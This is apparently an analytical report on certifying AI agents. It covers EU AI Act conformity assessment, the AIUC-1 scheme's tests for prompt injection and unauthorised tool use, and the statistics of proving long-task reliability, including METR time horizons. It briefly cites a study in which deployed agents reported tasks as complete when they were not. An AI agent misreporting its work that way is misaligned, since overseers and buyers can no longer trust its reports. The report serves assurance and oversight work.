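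They argue that the assessment covers behaviour within certain boundaries, and that the provider must be able to show that the agent stays within them. In their view, a provider that cannot detect a departure cannot demonstrate effective oversight, consistent accuracy and robustness, or adequate logging and monitoring. They conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market.

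The word "untraceable" matters here, because an agent that chooses among documented tools, or uses information from earlier in the same session, can remain within what the provider tested. The paper also describes minimum steps that might make drift traceable. The provider would keep dated versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules, compare its behaviour with the assessment results, and reassess it if the difference passes a set limit. Logs alone may not be enough, so the provider also needs to check what the agent actually did. The paper cites a study of deployed agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

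The legal reasoning seems sound insofar as a provider that cannot notice drift can hardly claim consistent performance throughout the system's life. But it is an interpretation, and by early 2026 no authority had announced an enforcement action that could test it. The paper, which appeared in April 2026, describes the requirements as already binding, but under the July amendment a new hiring agent has to meet them only from December 2027. Even then, the provider will decide whether its agent's drift is traceable, and an authority may not disagree until the agent has rejected thousands of people.

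It is also unclear how far the standards will help. Nannini and colleagues quote a report by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues are slightly more optimistic, and expect the drafts to deal with agents' access rights and the danger that an agent evades human oversight. But they find no adequate treatment of agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools that an agent discovers only while working. If the hiring agent finds and connects to a new background-check service in week four, the supplier's assessment will not have covered that service.

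The Commission has not answered this criticism point by point. By April 2026 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had issued no guidance specifically on agents, and in its public FAQ it described its considerations on them as "only preliminary". The office did confirm that the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities are particularly relevant to agents, and that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether the model poses systemic risk. The Commission had also missed its February deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The July amendment sets deadlines for several other guidelines, but none for guidelines specifically on agents.

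The amended Act mentions agents once, in a new annex that lists codes for the kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Generative systems have a different code, so it is unclear whether an agent built on a language model belongs under one code or both. The codes do not affect the hiring agent, because no notified body assesses it under the Act.

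Certifiers also have difficulty classifying EN 18286. Accreditation separates the certification of persons, products and management systems, and a certification scheme has to fit one of these categories. Nannini and colleagues observe that the standard uses a management system to place requirements on a product, the AI system, so it fits none of them cleanly. For the full Annex VII procedure, however, Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because the procedure includes an examination of technical documentation.

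### What a notified body need not check

A case about breast implants shows how limited a notified body's duties can be. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed the manufacturer's quality system under the medical devices directive of 1993. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the manufacturer eight times, always with advance notice. It did not inspect the business records or order an inspection of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the silicone.

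In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty under the directive to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But it did have to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim damages from one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

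The ruling does not directly govern the AI Act, which has its own text. Annex VII goes further than the directive in one respect, by requiring the notified body to run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. But the basic design is similar, in that the notified body audits the quality system and examines documents the provider has prepared. EU medical device law has since introduced unannounced audits, which Annex VII does not mention.

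For an agent, the logs of its real work are the closest equivalent of the silicone invoices. If courts followed the same reasoning, a notified body that saw no sign of trouble might not have to read those logs, even if they contained evidence of the agent's failures. The certificate does not imply that the notified body observed the agent at work, so a buyer should ask what the body examined and whether it ran its own tests.

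Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have also criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. A notified body that refuses too many certificates may lose clients to a more lenient one. Jacobs and colleagues do not reply to this point directly, but they describe the safeguards. Notified bodies must be independent and impartial. Accreditation is the preferred way for them to show competence, and in each member state a single non-profit body with public authority grants it and monitors the holders. Jacobs and colleagues also find the requirements for assessors generally well suited to AI. They work for Germany's accreditation body, though they write in their own name.

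These safeguards address concerns about assessors' competence better than concerns about who pays them. An accreditor can withdraw accreditation from an assessor that employs unqualified people or ignores its own procedures, but the assessor still depends on fees from companies that want a favourable decision. However, the implant case is weak evidence that payment corrupts assessors, because the manufacturer was deceiving its assessor. A publicly funded inspector who announced every visit and did not read the invoices might also have missed the silicone.

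The July amendment changes the relationship between provider and notified body in a small group of cases. The AI Office generally becomes responsible for any third-party assessment that the Act requires before sale if the same company or corporate group provides both the general-purpose model and the AI system built on it, or if the AI system forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf and can withdraw the task at once if the body performs it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the body answers to the Commission, which should weaken the incentive to please the provider. The rule for companies that build both model and system excludes AI in regulated products, and among Annex III uses only biometric systems can need a notified body, so the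 rule will mostly affect model developers that also sell biometric systems.

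## What do the certificates now offered for AI agents attest?

A company looking for an invoice agent in late 2026 can find products with a certificate designed for agents. BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, announced on 18 November that it was the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn the AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The British standards body BSI and the engineers' association IEEE also run AI certification schemes, but these are not specific to agents.

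### What AIUC-1 covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a private standard. The company describes the current arrangements in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Each certificate applies to an identified agentic system. Outside auditors assess the supplier's controls, AIUC tests the agent, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the material. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser describes annual audits with quarterly retests.

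The 15 July 2026 release has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. ElevenLabs, a certified supplier of voice agents, counts 130 controls under these requirements. Half are mandatory and the rest are optional, depending on what the agent does.

The supplier submits policies, technical documentation, records of its own testing and plans for handling failures. The audit firm Sensiba, in *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, describes a review of this material followed by tests for invented facts, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in text it reads. Sensiba says that the auditor also reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate.

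For the invoice agent, the most relevant requirements are D003 and D004. Under D003, the supplier must have safeguards that stop the agent from using its tools beyond its authority. The evidence might be a bank connection that accepts only one approved payment function and rejects payments above 5,000 euros. Under D004, outside experts test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool. The experts try to provoke unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope.

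Other requirements call for quarterly tests of harmful output, output outside the agent's scope, invented facts, resistance to attack, and any other risks the supplier has identified in its product. None of these requirements sets a pass mark, and the testers define the scope and methods from the supplier's list of risks. Two certified invoice agents could therefore misdirect payments at quite different rates.

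Several controls that matter for a month of unsupervised payments are optional. AIUC treats human approval of sensitive tool use as a supplemental control. The supplier may also leave out continuing monitoring across risk categories, flagging of high-risk outputs for human review, and mechanisms that let users pause or stop the agent. A certified agent may have all of these, but the buyer has to check the audit report.

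### What an AIUC-1 certificate leaves out

An AIUC-1 certificate supports the claim that, at the time of the audit, the supplier had the applicable controls in place for one configuration of a particular agent, and that this configuration had gone through AIUC's tests. AIUC states that certification and assurance should not imply a guarantee of safety or move accountability away from the company that uses the agent.

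AIUC also distinguishes certification from what it calls deployment-specific assurance. Certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria. Deployment-specific assurance assesses whether the controls suit one defined use in one environment and, where relevant, whether they work there. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a bank has configured and controlled an agent properly.

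The auditors draw this line less sharply. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), from the first firm that AIUC authorised to do the audits, describes the standard as an evaluation of specific agent deployments. That description suits a company that has its own internal agent certified. It suits a vendor that sells one agent to several hundred accounts departments less well, because each customer connects its own bank, sets its own limits and decides who reviews changes to supplier details. If the auditor evaluated the agent with a 5,000-euro payment limit and a customer sets the limit at 50,000, the certificate gives little assurance about the larger payments.

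The supplier also has considerable control over what the auditor sees. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data flows to submit. (AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July, but for the board's glossary.) The supplier also chooses the auditor. Zeltser compares this with SOC 2, a common report on a service company's controls, where auditors' promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened the report's credibility.

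### Who checks the certifier

Schellman describes an assessment in four steps that typically take four to eight weeks. AIUC's team looks for gaps in the supplier's safeguards and evidence, works with the supplier to close them, and tests the agent. The auditor then carries out the full audit. AIUC therefore helps prepare the agent it will test and certify. ISO/IEC 17029 bars an assessor from confirming a claim it helped to establish, and ISO/IEC 17065 similarly bars product certifiers from consulting for their clients. A private scheme need not follow either standard, and the auditor's separate role is a partial safeguard. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as an adviser.

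"Accredited" also means less here than in ISO's system. AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard, and no outside accreditation body is involved. This is easy to miss on BSI's page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, where BSI offers to audit the operational controls for AIUC-1. The page lists accreditation by three national bodies among the reasons to choose BSI, but that accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard.

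AIUC also has a financial interest. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. Zeltser considers this the most consequential structural problem and compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to certify carefully, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money.

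The strength of the founders' reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears, since a company that pays claims itself has more to lose than one that sells another insurer's policies. Either way, the company receives the fee for a certificate well before any losses.

Accountants may bring some outside discipline. In October the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, and AIUC launched what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining the two existing assessments. A buyer would learn about the supplier's general controls and its agent together, but the combination does not obviously change how anyone tests the agent.

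### The BSI schemes and IEEE CertifAIEd

BSI launched three schemes in October 2026, covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026).

The biometric work is the most closely tied to law. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* offers to assess a provider's technical documentation, quality management system and supporting evidence. In March, BSI gained accreditation to do this for systems that identify people at a distance, recognise emotions or categorise people by physical or behavioural traits. The invoice agent does none of these things, so this assessment does not apply to it. BSI's page advertises "accredited CE certification", but accreditation is not designation as a notified body, and a provider that needs a notified body's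 certificate should check for the designation.

For language models, BSI already had a service called AI Performance, which it says tests algorithms and datasets to check that systems perform as intended in real-world conditions. A certificate for a language model's performance would not cover the rest of the invoice agent, including its payment limit. The risk management scheme is less directly concerned with behaviour. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, it could confirm that the supplier manages the risk of misdirected payments without showing how often they happen.

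IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™* describes its programme as a way for organisations and individuals to demonstrate responsible AI against ethical criteria in four areas: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. One branch certifies professionals. The bias criteria bear directly on whether the hiring agent treats applicants fairly. They would be less useful to an accounts department that wants to know whether its money will reach the right suppliers, though the accountability criteria might help it establish who is responsible for a mistake.

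| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | What the certificate is mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Controls, documents, code and logs, plus tests of the agent | An outside auditor every year, and AIUC at least every three months | A configuration, with behaviour in tests as part of the evidence |
| BSI, high-risk biometrics | Technical documentation, quality management system and supporting evidence | BSI | A configuration, and the organisation's quality system |
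| BSI, language-model performance | Presumably a model's results on chosen tests | BSI | Behaviour in tests |
| BSI, product risk management | Presumably the provider's handling of a product's risks | BSI | An organisation's process |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Adherence to criteria on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | An assessor under IEEE's programme | An organisation's practice, or a person's competence |

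The schemes differ this much partly because their designers have had no finished international template for AI. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, are preparing one. *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), a notice of the draft from the German standards body DIN, describes it as a high-level framework and guidance for developing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. The draft dates from August 2026 and was open for comment until 3 November, so BSI launched its schemes before the guidance was final.

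### Runs that last days or weeks

No scheme in the table appears to require a test run that lasts days or weeks. AIUC-1 is the most relevant because it tests whole agents. Its requirements specify how often to test and which risks to cover, but not how long a run must last. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a public copy of D004, lists the risks, the three-month interval and the expected report, but also gives no minimum length. The usual unit of testing seems to be a prompt or a tool call.

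A tester could therefore meet the requirement by sending each of 5,000 hostile emails to a freshly started copy of the invoice agent. The results would be good evidence about whether the agent accepts a forged change of bank details from a single email, but poor evidence about errors that it saves early in the month and relies on weeks later, since no copy in the test would have run that long.

Long runs are also hard to fit into the timetable. If the whole assessment takes four to eight weeks, including the time to close gaps, a month-long run would take up at least half of it, and a failure in the fourth week would mean starting again. Simulated time could shorten the run, because a test environment can deliver a month of invoices in a day or two, and the agent would still face the same sequence of dependent steps. No requirement prevents AIUC from testing this way.

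AIUC seems aware of the issue. It advised the Financial Stability Board that monitoring should evaluate the sequence and consequences of an agent's actions as well as its final outputs. AIUC-1 requires logs of the agent's activity, which could supply some of this evidence. An auditor who already reviews production logs could follow one customer's payments through March and see how an early error spread. But the auditor would have to choose that sample, and the agent would have to have run for a month before the audit.

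### What governments have chosen to do

The UK government has focused on the assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the country's AI assurance market had over 524 companies and was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It projects a value of more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Independent firms make up a relatively small part of this market, since developers and users of AI can also assess their own systems.

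The department considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual assurance professionals, certifying assessment processes, and accrediting firms. It regarded the first as the most promising initial step. The other two need settled standards for assessors to apply, and the department thought AI assurance was not mature enough for that.

The reasoning seems right for agents, because a fixed test procedure may be out of date within months, while a competent tester can adapt. But a certificate for the tester gives the buyer less direct evidence about the agent. A well-qualified professional with two days and no access to the logs will still produce a weak report. The roadmap also dates from the Starmer government, which has since left office.

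In the United States, NIST has left standards for AI agents largely to industry. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, of February 2026, lists three lines of work: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST invited comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors.

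Identity and authorisation matter for certification because an assessor can confirm that an agent stayed within its permissions only if the bank's records show which agent made a payment and on whose authority. But they concern what an agent is allowed to do, and a correctly identified agent with valid permission can still pay the wrong supplier. NIST's later work relevant to assessors has been more general. Its August TEVV-Athlon draft, for example, gives assessors a way to design tests but no list of requirements that an agent could pass or fail.

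Singapore started with practical tests of deployed applications. In one case from the AI Verify Foundation (2025), which promotes AI testing there, the specialist firm Verify AI assessed a multinational insurer's public chatbot that gives advice on better driving habits. The main concern was that the chatbot might invent information. The testers used a language model to generate questions from the chatbot's designated knowledge base and checked whether the chatbot's answers were accurate. They then stress-tested it with further questions to see whether its answers were consistent and whether it refused to answer.

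This approach suits a claim about a specific application, because the knowledge base supplies both the questions and a standard for the answers. An accounts department's register of suppliers is a partial equivalent. But a chatbot's reply is finished once the user has read it, whereas the invoice agent uses its ledger entries in later work. Extending Singapore's method to agents would mean writing down in advance what a correct ledger should contain, then checking the ledger against that after many steps.

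### Are early schemes worth having?

Supporters of early schemes argue that companies are already buying agents. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter written by a member of the AIUC-1 consortium, argues that organisations without standards have to improvise and usually do so poorly. For example, an accounts department that writes its own questionnaire may ask about encryption but forget to ask who can change the payment limit. AIUC-1 at least gives the department a list that covers risks specific to agents, along with evidence from someone other than the seller.

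Insurers have a similar need. An insurer that covers the invoice agent has little loss history to base its price on. It can still use evidence that the bank enforces the 5,000-euro limit, because such a control limits the loss even if nobody knows the agent's error rate. If insurers share what they learn from claims, they may be the first to find out whether certified agents fail less often than others.

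The less visible benefit is record-keeping. AIUC-1 requires a supplier to define its risks, test before deployment, name the people who approve changes, and keep logs. A later assessor with a stricter standard would need the same records. Without logs from March, for example, no verification body can confirm in June that the agent made no unauthorised payment in March.

Buyers can see a certification mark without seeing the report that explains it. BSI tells suppliers on its page that AIUC certification helps to demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC itself says that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, but it says so in a long consultation response that few buyers will read. *What is AIUC-1*, from the consultancy CompliancePoint, describes the certificate as evidence that an organisation takes AI governance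 seriously and has implemented and tested controls. A buyer who saw all of these descriptions could reasonably conclude that the mark covers the company, the product and its use in the buyer's own office.

Reading too much into a certificate does the most harm when it leads buyers to skip checks they would otherwise have made. For example, a department that would have reviewed every payment in the first month may not do so because the agent is certified. AIUC itself warns that reliance on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If a test method misses errors that build up over a month, it will miss them in every agent it is used to test, and hundreds of customers could relax their checks at the same time.

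These objections seem to apply more to how people advertise the certificates than to the work behind them. Zeltser advises treating an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, and asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also recommends asking for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A department that plans to run an agent unattended for a month should also ask how long the longest test run lasted and whether anyone checked the ledger afterward.

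## How many tests would a reliability claim about long tasks need?

A certifier could go further than AIUC-1 requires by running the invoice agent through whole months of prepared work and counting the months that end with a correct ledger and no misdirected payment. We will assume for now that these months are a fair sample of the agent's work in real offices, although agents can behave differently in use. The number of months needed then depends on the failure rate the supplier wants to claim and the confidence the buyer wants in that claim.

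### Counting clean months

Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets a month wrong. If the runs are independent, the agent completes *n* months without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the certifier needs a test that an agent with a failure rate of *p* would pass at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

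*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

which the certifier rounds up to a whole number of runs.

| Claim: the agent fails in fewer than | Clean runs needed | Total agent time | Payments, at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of months | 29 | 29 agent-months (2.4 years) | 5,800 |
| 1% of months | 299 | 299 agent-months (25 years) | 59,800 |
| 0.1% of months | 2,995 | 2,995 agent-months (250 years) | 599,000 |

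For low failure rates the answer is close to 3/*p*, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

The supplier can avoid a 25-year wait by running 299 copies of the agent side by side, which would take a month, or less in simulated time. Most of the expense is in preparation and marking, because the certifier needs 299 different months, each with its own suppliers, emails and attempted frauds, and must check 299 ledgers. If preparing and marking one month took a bookkeeper a week, the 1% claim would need about six years of one person's work and the 0.1% claim nearly sixty.

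Testing single invoices instead would not reduce the number of payments needed. If errors are independent, a 1% monthly failure rate corresponds to about one wrong payment in 20,000, and the certifier would need roughly 60,000 clean payments to support that rate, about as many as the 299 months contain. Single invoices are easier to prepare, but testing them would miss errors that carry over from one invoice to another.

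A good agent can easily fail this test. If the invoice agent fails in 0.5% of months, half the claimed limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 months without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail in only about one month in 2,800. The certifier can allow one failure, but then needs 473 runs for the same confidence. It must also set that rule in advance. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of months has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so a supplier that repeats the whole test 14 times has a better than even chance of passing at least once.

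### How small errors accumulate

Suppose the invoice agent takes 1,000 steps to do a month's work, or five for each invoice, and has a 99.9% chance of performing each step correctly. If the steps are independent and any error means the month's work fails, the agent's chance of success is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance, it could make only about one error in 100,000 steps.

The 37% figure is too low if the agent catches its own mistakes. An agent that corrects nine out of ten errors before they matter would finish 90% of its months cleanly. The figure is also too low if errors come in bunches, because the same number of errors then falls in fewer months. But a claim about the share of clean months counts a month with many errors as one failure. In an accounts department, a single wrong entry in the supplier register could send ten payments to a stranger, and that would still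 count as one failure.

An estimate that assumes a constant error rate per step is too optimistic if the agent becomes less reliable as the month goes on, for example because it has to keep track of more correspondence. If the error rate doubles halfway through, the chance of a month without errors drops to 22%. A certifier who measured the error rate only on the first fifty steps would miss the increase.

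### When runs are not independent

The formula for *n* also assumes that runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* compares METR's data with what we would expect if they were. Under METR's usual kind of model, the AI should have either succeeded every time or failed every time in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs, but this happened in 83% of them. An AI that has solved a task once will probably solve it again, so another run adds little information.

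For the invoice agent, 300 clean runs might consist of 50 prepared months with six runs of each. If the agent always did the same thing in the same month, the 300 runs would give only as much evidence as 50, and the certifier could claim only that the failure rate is below 5.8%, rather than below 1%. Real agents vary between runs of the same month, so the right figure would lie between the two. A certificate that gives the number of runs should therefore also give the number of distinct situations.

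Dependence between runs can also help the certifier. If the certifier deliberately spreads the months over the known kinds of trouble, in proportion to how often each occurs, it avoids the repeats that a random draw would produce. An agent with a given average failure rate is then no more likely to pass than under a random draw, and may be less likely, so 299 runs can be more than enough.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

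Engineers working on safety-critical software reached the limits of this method decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems that must fail less than once in ten million hours. The usual target for catastrophic failures on airliners is one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 34 years for ten thousand copies running at once.

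Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular workaround of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, three moderately reliable programs could make one extremely reliable system, but experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Measuring how rarely they fail together requires the very long tests that the method was supposed to avoid. The same difficulty applies when a second agent checks an invoice agent's payments, particularly if both use the same language model.

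In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before the cars go on sale.

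The invoice agent's 1% claim is much more modest. One bad month in a hundred is one failure in about 73,000 hours, even if the agent works around the clock, so testing could support the claim, though it would be expensive. Testing could not support a similar claim about the worst failures. To show that the agent will empty the company's account in fewer than one month in 100,000, the certifier would need about 300,000 agent-months of testing without that failure.

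### What prior evidence can add

The calculation so far ignores anything the certifier knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. If the certifier starts with no knowledge and considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, it still needs 298 months without a failure, instead of 299, to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%.

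Real knowledge of the system can reduce the number of tests needed by far more. Suppose the certifier narrows the claim to payments to unregistered accounts, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the bank's software makes such payments impossible. If it spreads the other 50% evenly over all failure rates, 16 clean months are enough. If the certifier thinks that chance is only 10%, it needs 75 clean months.

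The 16-month figure depends heavily on how the certifier spreads its remaining doubt across possible failure rates. An even spread puts most of that doubt on agents that fail very often, which a few clean months can rule out. Another certifier might be just as confident in the bank's software but think that, if the block does have a hole, the agent will find it in slightly more than 1% of months. That certifier needs 293 clean months. Nobody could tell from the first 16 which certifier is right, because an agent that fails in 1% of months would usually get through 16 without a failure.

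*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an assessor who starts with almost no knowledge of a system, and then sees it run without failure for some period, should give it only about even odds of running that long again without failure. After a year of clean months, the invoice agent would thus have about an even chance of another clean year. An assessor can end up believing in an extremely low failure rate after a test of practical length only if they believed in a rate close to it before the test.

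Prior evidence therefore helps most when it has independent support. An inspector who has examined the bank's block and tried to get a payment past it has a reason for a strong prior. The record of an earlier version is harder to use. If version 4.1 completed 200 clean months, the certifier could count all, half or none of them towards version 4.2, and would then need about 100, 200 or 300 new clean months. Further tests of version 4.1 would not show how many to count.

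### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best public data on how often AI agents complete long tasks come from METR, and they concern much lower levels of reliability. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. When it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or a similar substitute, as it did for 29% of the 228 tasks according to Nguyen and Fithian. The AI then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

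METR fits a curve to these results. In the form that METR set out in March 2026, slightly rearranged, the probability that an AI completes a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both separately for each AI. The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, not how long the agent runs. An agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

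METR warned in a January 2026 note that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that people can delegate shorter tasks to AI. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially if errors are serious and hard to spot. Closing a company's books is probably an example. An agent with a 50% horizon of exactly one month would, on average, get the ledger wrong every other month.

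The 50% success rate can also combine very different kinds of task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't indicate which tasks are in which group.

METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems with clear success criteria. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizon, found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI operates a computer by looking at the screen, as an invoice agent might have to do with an old accounting program. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the horizons at 80% success inferred from METR's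 chart are 33 times those OpenAI reported for its internal work.

### From 50% to 99%

Horizons become much shorter as the required success rate rises. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the 80% horizon at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. If METR's formula held for success rates up to 99%, that ratio would make the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than four minutes.

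METR publishes no such figure, and for good reason. Its curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit very reliable and very unreliable performance separately. In its March analysis, METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this could only improve the model's results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The best-fitting curve was steeper without the surprising failures on easy tasks.

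According to METR's January note, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. That is close to the 299 clean runs in the table and more than the 228 tasks in METR's whole suite, which range from about a second to 30 hours long. If each band covered one doubling of length, the eleven bands from one minute to 34 hours would need about 3,300 tasks. METR normally makes 1,000 or more runs per model, but it spreads them over all the lengths and repeats each task several times.

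The note adds that measuring a 99% horizon requires far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be broken, unfair or wrongly marked. If 2% were, even a perfect AI would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. The invoice test has the same weakness, because if the answer key is wrong for 1% of the prepared months, an agent that never makes a mistake has only a 5% chance of being marked correct on all 299 months tested. The certifier would have to investigate each apparent failure, and examine the apparent successes with equal care to avoid favouring the agent.

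### Measurements in 2026

Even the 50% horizon became hard to measure as models improved. In the January note, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

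The intervals widened because the models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving METR with too few failures to set an upper limit. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate for Opus 4.6, which he recalled as about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR left out the public tasks, the same model's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

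Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. At that price, one attempt at each of 300 such tasks would cost $2.4 million, and METR typically wants about four attempts at each task. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up weeks of their time. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the suite it introduced in January.

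On 20 November 2026 METR published its update, by Kinniment and colleagues, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about a working week in the results, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It takes both figures from the technology news site The Information. In January METR had given six to seven months as the long-run doubling time.

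At the new pace, the 50% horizon for software tasks would reach a working month of 167 hours around mid-2027. If horizons at higher reliability follow a similar trend, as METR expects, and if the factor of 200 between the 50% and 99% horizons is right, AI would be 99% reliable on month-long software tasks in late 2029. This projection combines several uncertain extrapolations and does not cover accounts departments, so it cannot justify a certificate. It does suggest that 99% reliability on month-long software tasks may be a few years away rather than decades.

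Work that requires judgement has become harder to measure, because no program can mark it. In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to a Newsroom America report on an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Human scoring is slow, and experts disagree, so it would be difficult to keep marking errors far below 1%. For the invoice agent, a program can check whether each payment went to the right account. But an accountant may need half an hour to decide whether the agent was right to hold back a payment over a disputed delivery, and a second accountant might decide differently.

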